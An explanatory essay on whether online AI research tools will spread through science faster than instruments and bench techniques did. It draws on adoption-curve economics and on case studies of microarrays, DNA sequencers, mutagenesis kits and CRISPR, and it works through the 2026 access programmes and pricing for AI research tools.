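# Will software-delivered AI tools spread through science faster than equipment-based techniques?

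## What it means for a research method to spread

The diffusion of a research method is its spread through a population of researchers over time. New methods have often taken years to spread from the laboratories that invented them to most of a field. AI tools include specialised models, each built for one scientific task such as predicting the structure of a protein, and large language models (LLMs), which work through text and code and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people expect these tools to spread much faster than microscopes, DNA sequencers or bench techniques did, because scientists can reach them over the internet and can often instruct LLMs in plain language. Whether they are right depends on what delays the adoption of a method and how many of those delays disappear when the method is software.

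Scientists get a software-delivered tool as a download, a database or an online service. To use an equipment-based technique, they have to buy a physical instrument or book time on one. The most obvious difference is marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more user or one more use. A protein database can serve another biologist for almost nothing, but a maker of electron microscopes has to build another microscope to supply another customer.

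The buyer of the microscope also has other expenses. According to *AI and scientific productivity*, an OECD essay on science policy, a major instrument usually needs refurbished or purpose-built rooms, skilled technical staff, and facilities for preparation and analysis. Economists call these complements, meaning inputs without which a tool yields little. Software needs complements too. The OECD essay notes that a laboratory may pay nothing directly for a proven model from a library, but that AI tools still depend on wider systems for collecting, curating, storing and validating data, and that both capital and labour costs may rise at the research frontier. Software therefore differs fairly clearly from equipment in its low marginal cost, but both depend on complements.

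### Three awkward cases

CRISPR is a technique for editing DNA at a chosen place. A laboratory can start with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries the genes for the cutting machinery. The plasmid is a physical object rather than software, but it is cheap, and a biologist can grow more of it in bacteria. A working wet lab (a laboratory that handles physical samples such as cells, proteins or chemicals) needs no new instrument to use it, so CRISPR is neither software-delivered nor equipment-based. Its quick adoption is therefore evidence about how cheap methods spread among laboratories that already have everything else the method requires. When a software tool spreads quickly, the reason may likewise be its low price rather than its delivery as software.

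An instrument rented as a service is still an equipment-based technique, but with a shorter initial delay. A laboratory that sends its samples to a sequencing centre avoids buying and installing a machine, along with much of the staffing. The marginal cost remains because each additional customer needs a slot on the machine, and once the slots are full, customers have to wait.

An AI model that needs its own graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, is the hardest case to classify as software-delivered or equipment-based. Copying the model costs almost nothing, but to run it a laboratory may have to order hardware or queue for a shared cluster, much as it would have to buy a microscope. If a company runs the same model on its own chips and offers it through a web page, the user no longer needs that hardware. The same model can therefore belong to either category,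 depending on how it reaches the user. A workable way to classify a tool is by what someone must physically supply before one more researcher can start using it.

### Four stages

"Spread" can also mean access, trial, routine use, or effective use. Access means that a researcher could use the tool, and trial means that they have used it at least once. Use is routine when the tool is a regular part of their work, and effective when it changes which results they get or how quickly.

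An adoption lag is the time between a method's first availability and a specified stage of use in a specified population. In *The Interweaving of Diffusion Research and American Science and Technology Policy*, Feller (2018) similarly defines diffusion as spread through a specified population, political entity or region. The choice of population matters because the lag until half of all chemists use a method may differ by years from the lag until half of the chemists who already write code use it.

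One method can spread faster than another at first but take longer to be used well, as in this invented example. Suppose half of a field has access to an online tool on the day of its release, has tried it after one year, uses it routinely after four, and uses it effectively after nine. For a rival instrument, half the field has access after five years, has tried it after six, uses it routinely after seven, and uses it effectively after eight. The software is five years faster at access and one year slower at effective use. This pattern is plausible because instruments are expensive, and a group that has spent a large grant on one has usually picked a problem for it and found someone to run it. A free tool also attracts many users who have no particular problem in mind.

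### The adoption curve

Plotted against time, the share of a population that has adopted a technology often makes an S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. Economists have fitted such curves since Zvi Griliches's 1957 work on hybrid corn, usually with the logistic function:

share of adopters at time t = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

The ceiling K is the share that will ever adopt the method. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of K and is growing fastest. The growth rate b sets how steep the curve is.

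If p is adoption as a fraction of the ceiling, the curve can be rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(t − t₀). The left-hand side is ln 9 when p is 90% and −ln 9 when p is 10%, so the time from 10% to 90% is 2 ln 9 / b, or ln(81)/b. That is about 8.8 years at b = 0.5 per year and 4.4 years at b = 1. The same steps work for any pair of levels, and *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the general formula. Levinson points out in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026) that the choice of levels is only a convention. Measured from 15% to 85%, the curve with b = 0.5 takes 6.9 years, so two methods that spread at the same speed can appear to differ if they are timed over different windows.

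The ceiling is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe it while a technology is still spreading. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) fits a logistic curve to the world's stock of accelerators. If the 2014 stock amounted to 90% of potential demand, the stock would reach 95% by 2032, but that date is only as reliable as the 90% assumption. Forecasts for a new AI tool are even less reliable, because the early part of a logistic curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is a third of a field or all of it.

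Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, survey several explanations for why adoption follows an S-curve, and two of them have different implications for software. In "epidemic" models, people hold back because they lack information, which they can get only from those who have already adopted. In "probit" models, potential adopters face different costs and returns, and each adopts when the returns exceed the costs. A tool with almost no purchase price should bring in a large part of a field at once if the probit account is right, but a low price helps much less if the epidemic account is right, because the pace depends on contact with people who can already use the tool. Both accounts probably apply to research methods, in a mixture that may differ by stage. A low price matters most for access and trial, and contact with competent users matters more afterwards.

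### What fills an adoption lag

For a single laboratory, the lag before effective use has four parts: purchase and installation, learning, validation, and the supply of complements.

Learning a method can be slow even when the apparatus is cheap and the instructions are in print. Much of what an experimenter knows is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice or from colleagues and find hard to write down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the device, he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were doing so. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several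 had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. One laboratory could not machine the electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought necessary, while an American group used aluminium banister rail and had no trouble. Collins later told *Physics Today* that people who worked only from the articles ended up with something that merely looked like a laser, which means, in the terms used above, that they reached trial but got no further.

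Validation means establishing that a tool's output is correct enough for how it is used. It is hard to separate from learning, as another of Collins's cases shows. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) follows attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Moscow group had reported quality factors of up to 4 × 10⁸. For about twenty years no one outside Moscow got above roughly 5 × 10⁷, and Western physicists could not tell whether they lacked the skill or the right crystals, or whether the Russian result was wrong. A Glasgow team passed 10⁸ in June 1999, after exchanging visits with the Russians and working beside one of them. Collins attributes some but not all of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since the cold war had also kept the two communities apart.

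Both cases concern hands-on experiments, and software should do better. Collins lists "turnkey" packaging among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, and a program that runs identically for everyone is about as turnkey as a method can be. Users still have to judge which questions to put to it and when to disbelieve its answers. They can also skip validation. The OECD essay repeats an argument that statistics packages contributed to the misuse of statistical tests by hiding the analysis. Skipping validation shortens the lag to routine use, but more results later fail to hold up.

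In an invented example, purchase and installation might take four years, learning two, validation two and the supply of complements two. A laboratory that does these things one after another waits ten years. An online service might eliminate the time for purchase and installation, but the laboratory would still wait six years unless the other delays also shrank.

Laboratories rarely work in such strict order, though, and the saving depends on what overlaps with what.

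| Order of the work (invented numbers) | Lag with purchase | Lag without purchase | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four in sequence | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Complements gathered during the purchase, then learning, then validation | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Purchase first, then the other three together | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| All four together | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the laboratory hires staff and collects data while it waits, so eliminating the wait saves only two years. If gathering the complements took five years instead of two, that laboratory would save nothing, because the lag would be nine years with or without the purchase. In the third row, software cuts the lag by two-thirds. Expecting very fast diffusion therefore partly means assuming that researchers can learn a tool, check it and assemble what it needs at the same time.

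The table also treats the remaining delays as fixed, which favors software, because buyers sometimes get help that someone who downloads a free model may not. For example, the laboratories that sold rights to the gas laser gave buyers engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy, according to Collins.

"Faster" spread can mean that adoption happens earlier or that it rises more steeply, and one can happen without the other. If every laboratory in a field saves the same four years, the midpoint t₀ moves four years earlier but b does not change, so adoption still takes as long to go from 10% to 90%. The curve steepens only if the purchase had delayed some laboratories much more than others, as happens when rich groups buy at once and poor ones wait for a grant.

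### Arrival and intensity of use

Economists who study technology across countries draw a related distinction between how soon a technology arrives and how intensively people use it afterwards. Simple counts of adopters don't measure intensity. Comin and Mestieri observe that such a count treats a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They propose measuring use instead, such as the number of card transactions per person, which equals the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder.

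*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) reports that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively they are used. Comin and Mestieri describe a later test in which the logistic function fitted badly for 2,084 of 3,921 technology-country pairs (53%). The most common reason was that the ceiling kept rising, as it did for personal computers and cash machines. The ln(81)/b rule therefore suits counts of researchers better than counts of queries, which have no obvious maximum.

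Arrival and intensity can also move in opposite directions. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. On a graph of use against time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right and weak use shifts it down. The gap between rich and poor countries in arrival times narrowed over the period, while the gap in intensity widened. In the 2014 survey's estimates, mechanical cotton spindles took an average of 119 years to arrive in a country, and the average country then used them at about 98% of the Western level. The internet took an average of seven years to arrive and reached about 38%.

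Comin and Mestieri studied countries, not laboratories, and do not try to explain why intensity diverged, so their numbers do not apply to research, though the pattern might. Their measure of intensity includes the effect of any shortage of complementary inputs, among other things, and cheap delivery does not reduce that part of the lag.

The newer data on 4G, which seem to point the other way, measure access rather than use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the estimates to 31 technologies, including three generations of mobile network. It found that 4G arrived after two years on average, and that its intensity in developing economies was 135% of that in advanced ones. But the underlying series counts the people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. A count of researchers whose university holds a licence for an AI tool would have the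 same defect.

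## How instruments and bench techniques have spread

DNA microarrays took about ten years to go from patent application to common use. A microarray is a slide or chip that carries thousands of short pieces of DNA, each at a known position. A biologist washes a fluorescently labelled sample over it, and the spots that light up show which genes were active in the sample. Lenoir and Giannella (2006), in *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*, traced the method to Affymax, a Californian drug-discovery company that applied for a patent in June 1989. Its team described a working array in *Science* in 1991, though it carried protein fragments rather than DNA. A spin-off, Affymetrix, then developed DNA chips with grants from the US National Institutes of Health and other agencies. According to Lenoir and Giannella, Affymetrix launched its GeneChip commercially in 1998, and research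 with DNA chips took off in 1999.

They also counted how often later papers cited the first 130 articles on microarrays, which gives a rough adoption curve.

| Year | Citations to the first 130 articles | Share of the 2002 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 35 | 1% |
| 1995 | 51 | 1% |
| 1996 | 146 | 4% |
| 1997 | 462 | 12% |
| 1998 | 1,135 | 30% |
| 1999 | 2,285 | 60% |
| 2000 | 2,973 | 78% |
| 2001 | 3,386 | 88% |
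| 2002 | 3,830 | 100% |
| 2005 | 3,010 | 79% |

If the 2002 peak is the ceiling, the counts from 1997 to 2001 fit a logistic curve with a growth rate b of about 1 per year, so the climb from 10% to 90% took between four and five years. The flat stretch before the climb was about as long. The counts are crude because a paper filed under two fields counts twice, and a paper can cite a method without using it. Authors also stop citing the earliest articles once there are newer ones, so the fall after 2002 may not mean that fewer laboratories used microarrays.

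The early part of the lag was mostly product development. For most of the 1990s an outside laboratory had little to buy, and whom a scientist knew mattered a great deal. In the 130 articles, Stanford appeared 42 times as an author affiliation, Affymetrix 41 times and the NIH 22 times, and no other organisation appeared more than ten times. Affymetrix made the chips, Stanford was developing its own version, and the NIH worked with both. The same people supplied the chips and the advice on using them, so this record can't show whether outsiders lacked the chips or the advice.

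Money mattered more once DNA microarrays were on the market. Pat Brown's group at Stanford posted free plans for a robot that prints DNA spots onto slides, and in 1999 a major university laboratory could build the system for about $60,000. Nearly half of the scientists who used microarrays had built theirs locally, according to Lenoir and Giannella, although the home-made systems were generally less reliable. The NIH gave institutions grants to buy the technology. Even with free plans available, scientists still wanted training. When Brown led a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1999, there were eight times as many applicants as places. Sixteen people paid $1,955 each to learn to build and use a machine, and four of them paid another $30,000 to take one home.

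Validation and analysis came later still. Early users worried about the reliability of the chips, and some could not reproduce one another's results. They also had far more data than they were used to and had to recruit statisticians and computer scientists to interpret it. During 2001, genetics papers reached half of the total citations they would make to the early articles by 2005. Statistics papers reached half of theirs in 2003. Many laboratories were therefore producing microarray data while the methods for analysing it were still under development.

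### DNA sequencers

A new generation of DNA sequencers, which read millions of fragments at once, largely displaced microarrays. Biologists can use them to measure gene activity by converting a sample's RNA, the working copies of its active genes, into DNA and sequencing it. *Transcriptomics technologies*, a review of such methods, dates the first two surveys of human gene activity on this scale to 2008. RNA sequencing can work with about a thousandth as much RNA as a microarray needs, but preparing the samples and analysing the data take more labour.

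A laboratory that wants its own sequencer has to find the money, often in a grant round with fixed dates, then order the machine and wait for delivery. It also needs a suitable place for the machine. A cryo-electron microscope, which images frozen molecules, may need a purpose-built room, but sequencers have become much easier to house. Illumina's iSeq 100, on sale since 2018, is less than 17 inches high, according to CAP Today's *Next-Generation Sequencing Instruments* (2021). The MinION is smaller still and fits in one hand. In the international survey *Next-generation sequencing and bioinformatics capacity*, 59 of the 96 respondents who named an instrument had a MinION.

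Once a sequencer is running, the laboratory has to keep it calibrated, stock its chemicals and pay for repairs. A breakdown delays everyone who depends on it. Operators also need training, because much of the work is preparing samples. They break the genetic material into fragments, attach short tags that let the sequencer read them, and measure the concentration. The output then has to be stored and interpreted. In *Managing and Analyzing Next-Generation Sequence Data*, Richter and Sexton (2009) warned shared computing facilities to allow time for infrastructure upgrades, hiring and analysis tools, because the new machines were producing far more data than they had handled before.

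Most scientists avoid part of this work by sharing equipment. *Needs Assessment for Research Use of High-Throughput Sequencing* surveyed researchers at a large academic medical centre. Of those who sequenced within the institution, 58% used a core facility (a central laboratory that serves many groups), 45% used a collaborator's laboratory, and only 13% used a sequencer in their own laboratory. More than half of all current users sent samples to outside facilities. All of them still had to plan the experiment and interpret the results.

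Publication counts show how long the method took to spread within particular fields. *From transcriptomic profiling to precision oncology* found 3,460 publications on RNA sequencing in acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, between January 2007 and August 2025. Yearly output rose slowly at first, accelerated markedly after 2014, and was still growing roughly exponentially through 2024. Because the curve has no visible ceiling, it can't show when adoption passed 10% or 90%. The acceleration began three years after Illumina started selling the MiSeq, a popular benchtop sequencer, but sequencing was also getting cheaper. Publication counts also don't separate new users from heavier use by existing ones.

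Opioid research had its first RNA-sequencing study in 2014, according to *Functional genomic mechanisms of opioid action and opioid use disorder*, six years after the surveys of 2008. The review covers 29 studies that used sequencing and 37 that used microarrays, with sequencing gradually replacing microarrays. Laboratories can also be slow to acquire the instruments. Of the European forensic laboratories that answered the survey in *Progress in the implementation of massively parallel sequencing for forensic genetics*, 46% owned a new-generation sequencer, and another 26.7% had ordered one or planned to buy one within two years.

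For a laboratory that insists on its own machine, buying it is probably the longest wait. Where a core facility exists, a shortage of people who can analyse the data is a more likely cause of delay. *Catalyzing computational biology research at an academic institute through an interest network* reports that in January 2025 the website of Scripps Research, a biomedical institute, listed computational biology as a research area for only 24 of its 153 faculty members (16%). That figure understates the institute's computational skill, since many other laboratories there depend on computation without using the label.

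### Mutagenesis kits

Some bench methods need no new instrument. Site-directed mutagenesis lets a biologist change a chosen spot in a gene, for example to find out what a single amino acid does in a protein. Biologists had known how to do it since the 1970s, but the procedure remained cumbersome until 1988, when companies began to sell kits of tested materials with step-by-step instructions. The time and skill it required were therefore the main obstacles to its spread before 1988.

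Hu and Van den Bulte (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Status Effects in New Product Adoption*, studied how quickly 8,259 life scientists around the world began to use the kits between 1988 and 1997. Their nested case-control design compared each scientist who adopted with a sample of others who could have adopted at that time but had not. They measured scientists' status by citations to their work and, separately, by how central they were in the network of scientific collaboration.

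Scientists in the middle of the citation ranking adopted kits first. The journal publisher's summary, *Mid-level scientists most likely to use new research tools, study says* (2014), reports that scientists between the top 30% and top 40% by citations had about 50% higher odds of starting to use a kit than those in the bottom tenth, and about twice the odds of those in the top tenth. So the least cited scientists were also somewhat quicker to adopt than the most cited. Ranking scientists by their centrality in the collaboration network gave a similar pattern.

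Past collaborators also influenced whether scientists adopted a kit. After one more of their past collaborators had adopted one, scientists ranked between the top 40% and top 50% in eminence had about twice the odds of starting to use it as those in the top or bottom tenth. The most eminent scientists influenced their peers the most, though they were slow to adopt the kits themselves.

Hu and Van den Bulte explain the pattern by ambition and anxiety about status. People at the top see little need to improve their position and people at the bottom expect little from trying, so those in between respond most to a product that could help them publish faster. Another possible explanation is that a convenient kit may have saved leading laboratories less time, because they often have experienced staff and established procedures. Under either explanation, a low price and clear instructions did not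 lead everyone to adopt the kits at once. The kits fit both accounts of adoption in the models that Comin and Mestieri survey, because scientists differed in what they stood to gain and also responded to what people they had worked with were doing. A company that launches a research tool by giving it to famous professors may therefore be starting with some of its slowest adopters.

### CRISPR plasmids by post

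The CRISPR plasmid is the closest thing in biology to a cheap download. Laboratories that want another group's biological material often have to negotiate a material transfer agreement, a contract that can take months and has sometimes come with a demand for co-authorship. Addgene, a non-profit repository founded in 2004, removes most of that work by storing plasmids that scientists donate and mailing copies to other laboratories for $65 each. According to LaManna, who worked at Addgene, the inventors of CRISPR editing made their original plasmids available there as soon as the papers describing them came out. In 2012 and 2013, therefore, scientists could get the plasmids almost at once, at least if they were academics with a laboratory that could use them.

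*Running with (CRISPR) Scissors* (Zyontz, 2019) reports that CRISPR's share of all Addgene orders rose from 0.1% in 2012 to about 18% in 2015. By the end of 2016, four and a half years after the first editing paper, PubMed held more than 4,500 articles related to CRISPR. For microarrays, Lenoir and Giannella worked with 130 articles from all the years before 1999. The two counts are not directly comparable, because scientific publishing had grown and PubMed's total includes articles that only discuss CRISPR, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. CRISPR therefore seems to have spread faster than microarrays did, even though it is not software.

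Zyontz and a colleague, Neil Thompson, then matched Addgene's orders to scientists' publication records to see what happened after the plasmids arrived. Written Description's *Samantha Zyontz on CRISPR Adoption* (2018) summarises the work. Of 164,993 US authors who published in genetic engineering, 1.81%, or about 3,000, ordered CRISPR tools between 2012 and 2014. On average, 11.3% of those who ordered went on to publish with CRISPR, which would be about 340 people.

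An order is a fairly good sign that someone tried the technique, although counting orders misses people who got a plasmid from a colleague or grew their own copies. The 1.81% looks small for a technique famous for its speed, partly because one order can supply a whole laboratory, while the total of 164,993 counts every author separately. The figure is also early, covering less than three years.

After controlling for the quality of the researchers, Thompson and Zyontz found that scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, or in Berkeley, where the inventors worked, were no more likely to order CRISPR to experiment with than scientists elsewhere in the country. However, location had a large effect on who published. Scientists in Cambridge, where researchers had first made CRISPR work in mammalian cells, were more successful at turning their own mammalian experiments into papers.

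Cheap plasmids therefore did more to even out who tried CRISPR than who used it effectively. Publication is an imperfect measure of effective use, because some projects that began in 2014 would still have been running when the count ended and others may have failed for reasons unrelated to CRISPR. But these problems would explain the gap only if they were worse outside Cambridge. Local know-how is a simpler explanation, and it fits Collins's finding that laser builders succeeded only with help from people who already had a working device.

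The low price also changed who was in the field. In earlier work, Zyontz found that most of the growth in mammalian gene editing came from newcomers, and less came from existing specialists becoming more productive or from scientists who had previously worked on bacteria. A cheap tool can therefore enlarge the pool of possible adopters as it spreads, so the share who have adopted it may rise slowly even when their number rises fast.

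### Outside specialists

Some teams got their know-how by adding someone who already had it. Zyontz examined 611 papers that applied CRISPR to 228 human diseases between 2013 and 2016. She counted an author as an outside tool specialist if that person had published on CRISPR before publishing on the disease. Because Addgene supplied the plasmids to anyone, a specialist who co-wrote a paper had probably contributed skill. In the early microarray papers, a specialist could equally have contributed access to the chips.

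The diseases differed in how hard the affected cells were to edit. Scientists can take blood cells out of the body, edit them in a dish and put them back. They can't do that effectively with muscle, and brain cells are harder still because they do not replicate. CRISPR appeared in research on cystic fibrosis in 2013 and sickle cell anaemia in 2014, but not until 2017 in research on Huntington's disease.

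Outside specialists made up 33% of authors for diseases whose affected cells could not be edited outside the body, compared with 22% for the easier diseases. The difference remained after Zyontz adjusted for the date, the time since a disease's first CRISPR paper and the total amount of research on it. A second measure of difficulty, whether the cells replicate, had no significant effect when she tested it alone.

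In the harder diseases, the specialists' share rose after the first paper. It would probably have fallen if they had only needed to pass on a few tricks. Zyontz suggests that disease teams and the scarce specialists paired up most often on difficult problems whose solutions would be influential. The data leave out teams that failed to publish, so it is unclear how much of this came from need and how much from the specialists' preference. In the easier diseases, teams more often learned CRISPR themselves.

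A technique can spread quickly in one setting and slowly in another. In *‘Readiness’ as a model to explain the differing adoption rates*, Morrison and Bartlett (2026) compared gene editing in research laboratories and in industrial manufacturing. For these earlier stages, they adapted "institutional readiness", a framework that sociologists developed to assess how well hospitals are prepared to deliver advanced therapies. They attribute the rapid adoption in laboratories to CRISPR's close fit with techniques, skills and facilities that scientists already had. Adoption faltered in manufacturing, where companies were still working out how to produce edited cells at scale. Both settings used the same plasmid, so the difference came from the techniques, skills and facilities available to use with it.

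Some laboratories also lack those complements. More than ten years after the first CRISPR editing papers, Jemaà (2023), in *Demystification and feasibility of CRISPR technology and gene editing in African laboratories*, reported that the technique was still not well established in African laboratories, mainly because training was lacking and the technology was changing so fast. His consortium responded with a week of teaching in Tunis, which brought together more than 20 international speakers and trainers and over 200 researchers and students.

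The pace depends on more than fit with existing work. Leydesdorff and Rafols (2010), in *The Local Emergence and Global Diffusion of Research Technologies*, mapped publications on small interfering RNA, a bench tool for silencing genes, and on a type of solar cell. They attribute the different rates of diffusion to whether research had moved from questions within one discipline towards transfer to other users.

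### Is bench skill the reason?

Laboratories could use CRISPR and the mutagenesis kits with equipment they already owned, so these are a fairer comparison for an online tool than microarrays or sequencers.

The objection that CRISPR still demanded bench skill is partly right. Users had to keep cells alive, get the editing machinery into them and confirm that the edit had worked. Someone typing into a web page does none of this. Delivery into the cell is one of the hardest parts of gene editing, as the delays across diseases show, and an analysis program has no equivalent. If the gap between ordering and publishing came mostly from this bench work, it should be much smaller for software.

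But general bench skill can't have been the whole problem. All the scientists in Thompson and Zyontz's sample had published in genetic engineering, so most of them must have worked in laboratories that could handle cells and DNA. They lacked something more specific, which may have included knowing how to design and troubleshoot an experiment. A small demonstration in *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* offers weak support for this. A junior scientist and an undergraduate, both new to CRISPR, carried out gene-editing experiments with step-by-step guidance from an AI system. The junior scientist disabled a gene as part of a cancer project, and sequencing and functional tests confirmed the result. If written guidance was enough, part of what beginners lack is advice, which software can supply. But the demonstration involved only two people and had no comparison group,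 and ordinary instructions might have worked as well.

Research done entirely on a computer also has a gap between use and effective use. Programs for analysing gene activity cost almost nothing to copy and require no bench skills. Yet in the opioid review, the results of gene-activity studies were difficult to combine because researchers had analysed and reported them so differently. Only 3 of 44 articles gave the size and statistical significance of the change for every gene. Of 17 articles that published lists of affected genes, 6 reported no significance values, and the other 11 used widely varying cut-offs.

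Software should therefore close the part of CRISPR's gap that came from handling cells, but not necessarily the part that came from choosing a good experiment and interpreting the results. The Addgene records can't show how large each part was, because when an order never led to a paper, they don't include whether the cells or the plan had failed.

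## Low marginal cost and cloud delivery

CRISPR plasmids at $65 each made it cheap to try a new method, and an online AI tool can be even cheaper. In a hypothetical example, a microscope and an analysis program each cost $100 million to develop, but each microscope costs $200,000 to build, while each additional user of the program costs $10 to serve. With 1,000 customers, the average cost is $300,000 for a microscope and about $100,000 for the program. With 100,000 customers, the average falls to $201,000 for a microscope and $1,010 for the program. A software company that expects enough users can therefore set a price that a single scientist could afford.

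Delivery over the internet removes other delays. The user has to install an app at most, and doesn't need to prepare a room or wait for an engineer. The company can correct an error for everyone on the same day. Above all, a scientist can find out whether the tool works well before applying for a grant, whereas the buyer of an instrument usually has to guess.

*Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) describes a case in which getting access to a tool and trying it took less than a day. The author, at the University of Virginia, downloaded a new research app from Anthropic on the day it came out and asked it how the official threat categories of different groups of species had changed over time, a question they had put off for well over a year. The app ran for about two hours, mostly waiting for a database to supply records, and produced a first analysis with a few hundred lines of code. Effective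 use would take longer, because the author still wanted to verify everything before writing a paper and, after a quick look at the code, had already found choices they would not have made.

### When a tool is worth using

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a rule for when a research team should hand a task to a machine. He counts microscopes and centrifuges as machines as well as AI, so the same rule covers both kinds of tool:

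c = mw / (Hμ)

Here m is the machine's productivity at the task, H is a human's, μ is the machine's cost and w is the wage. A dollar buys m/μ of output from the machine and H/w from a person. The ratio of the first to the second is c, so the machine is worth using when c is at least 1. A machine that is less productive than a person can still be worth using if it is cheap enough. The rule is one step in a larger model of research output. It applies to each task separately, so a laboratory might sensibly use AI to write code but not to choose experiments.

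Jones's μ is a price per unit of machine input and leaves out the one-off setup cost. One way to include that cost is to spread it over the expected uses. If setup costs F, each use costs v and the laboratory expects N uses, then μ = v + F/N.

In the invented example below, the instrument is an automated microscope that images 100 samples an hour, while a person images 10. Its setup cost covers the purchase, the room and the training. The AI subscription costs $10 per analysis, and each analysis replaces ten hours of a researcher's work but needs one hour of supervision. Setting up the AI tool takes 40 hours, which includes learning to use it and connecting it to the laboratory's data.

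| | Instrument | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|
| One use | One hour of imaging | One analysis |
| Cost of the same work by hand, at $50 an hour | $500 | $500 |
| Running cost per use, v | $40 | $60 |
| c without the setup cost | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Setup cost, F | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| Uses needed before c reaches 1 | 870 | 5 |

Once both tools are running, the microscope is better value. But it isn't worth buying for a laboratory with only 500 hours of imaging, where c would be 0.6, compared with 2.1 at 2,000 hours. Almost any laboratory has the five analyses needed to justify setting up the AI tool. On the "probit" account of adoption, low setup costs should therefore let small laboratories adopt as early as large ones, which makes the adoption curve steeper as well as shifting it. A core facility has a similar effect for instruments, since ten laboratories can together reach the 870 hours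 needed to justify a microscope.

The difference is larger where wages are lower. If researchers earn $10 an hour, the microscope needs about 6,700 hours of use to pay for itself, because its price stays the same while the labour it saves is worth less. The subscription still needs only five analyses, because most of its cost is researchers' wages, which are also lower.

For the same reason, making the subscription free would change very little. The laboratory would save $10 on each analysis but would still need five analyses to recover its setup cost. Free access matters more than the savings because nobody has to approve a purchase and a scientist can measure m by trying the tool. The rule assumes that m is known, which is reasonable for a microscope with a published specification but not for an AI model that nobody has tried on the laboratory's own problem.

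### Current terms of access

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a programme to give 100,000 academic researchers free access to its advanced models, with the first 10,000 places set for that summer. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the access would last through 2027. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must verify their affiliation and describe their research, and those accepted can each invite four collaborators from the same institution. OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data by default, and it offers them training and specialist help.

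Invited collaborators count towards the programme's 100,000 places, so if each researcher invited four, it would reach 20,000 groups. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, so most of them will have to pay or use the ordinary free version. Initially, only researchers at selected research-intensive, degree-granting institutions can apply. This excludes small teaching colleges, where a free tool might help most, and favours universities that could probably have afforded a subscription.

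Anthropic has taken a similar approach with Claude Science, the app in the University of Virginia test. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and common analysis tools and keeps the code behind every figure. Scientists can run it on a laptop, a laboratory's Linux machine or a cluster's login computer. For large jobs, it can write and submit the work to the laboratory's own cluster or to Modal, a company that rents out processors, using from one graphics processor to hundreds.

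Claude Science needs a paid plan, but Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions for one year from August. Standard subscriptions are free, and those with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. The head of a research group must confirm that its members are eligible. On other business plans, an administrator has to switch Claude Science on, and Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* advises administrators on its largest plan to read the documentation first. If a university takes six months over such a review, adoption is still delayed, though by administration rather than purchasing.

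Scientists with bigger projects may still have to apply for funds. When Anthropic launched the app, it held a grant competition offering up to 50 projects as much as $30,000 each in credits. Applications closed on July 15, and the company promised decisions by July 31. The projects were to run from September to December.

### When use is expensive

An extra account costs an AI company almost nothing, but every answer takes computing. Ordinary questions take little, while an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps on its own) can take a great deal. In the University of Virginia test, two requests used up the subscription's five-hour allowance and then cost about $50 more, which the author thought incredibly cheap for the time saved.

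Companies often charge heavy users by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a June launch price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. By November, a newer version cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A job in which an agent reads 20 million tokens and writes one million would have cost $250 in June and $200 in November. A laboratory running this job on 250 days a year would pay $50,000 at the November price, enough to need a line in a grant budget.

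Some jobs cost far more. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how the company used its models to design small proteins that stick to chosen targets, an early step in some drug research. One session lasted 48 hours and could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, equivalent to about 260 processors running continuously. The processors ran specialised protein models under Claude's direction. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the full allowance would cost about $31,000, excluding Claude's own tokens. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, estimated that testing the designs in a laboratory probably cost another $100,000 or more.

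Such a job may still be worth the money. When the models worked on one target at a time, each target had up to 2,500 processor hours, which would cost $6,250 at the same assumed rent. If a specialist would need four weeks per target at $50 an hour, the labour saved is worth $8,000 and c is about 1.3. Including Claude's tokens would lower c, while including the processors a specialist would also need would raise it. But c is still far below the 8.3 of the everyday example, and the scientist has to spend several thousand dollars before learning whether the method works on their target.

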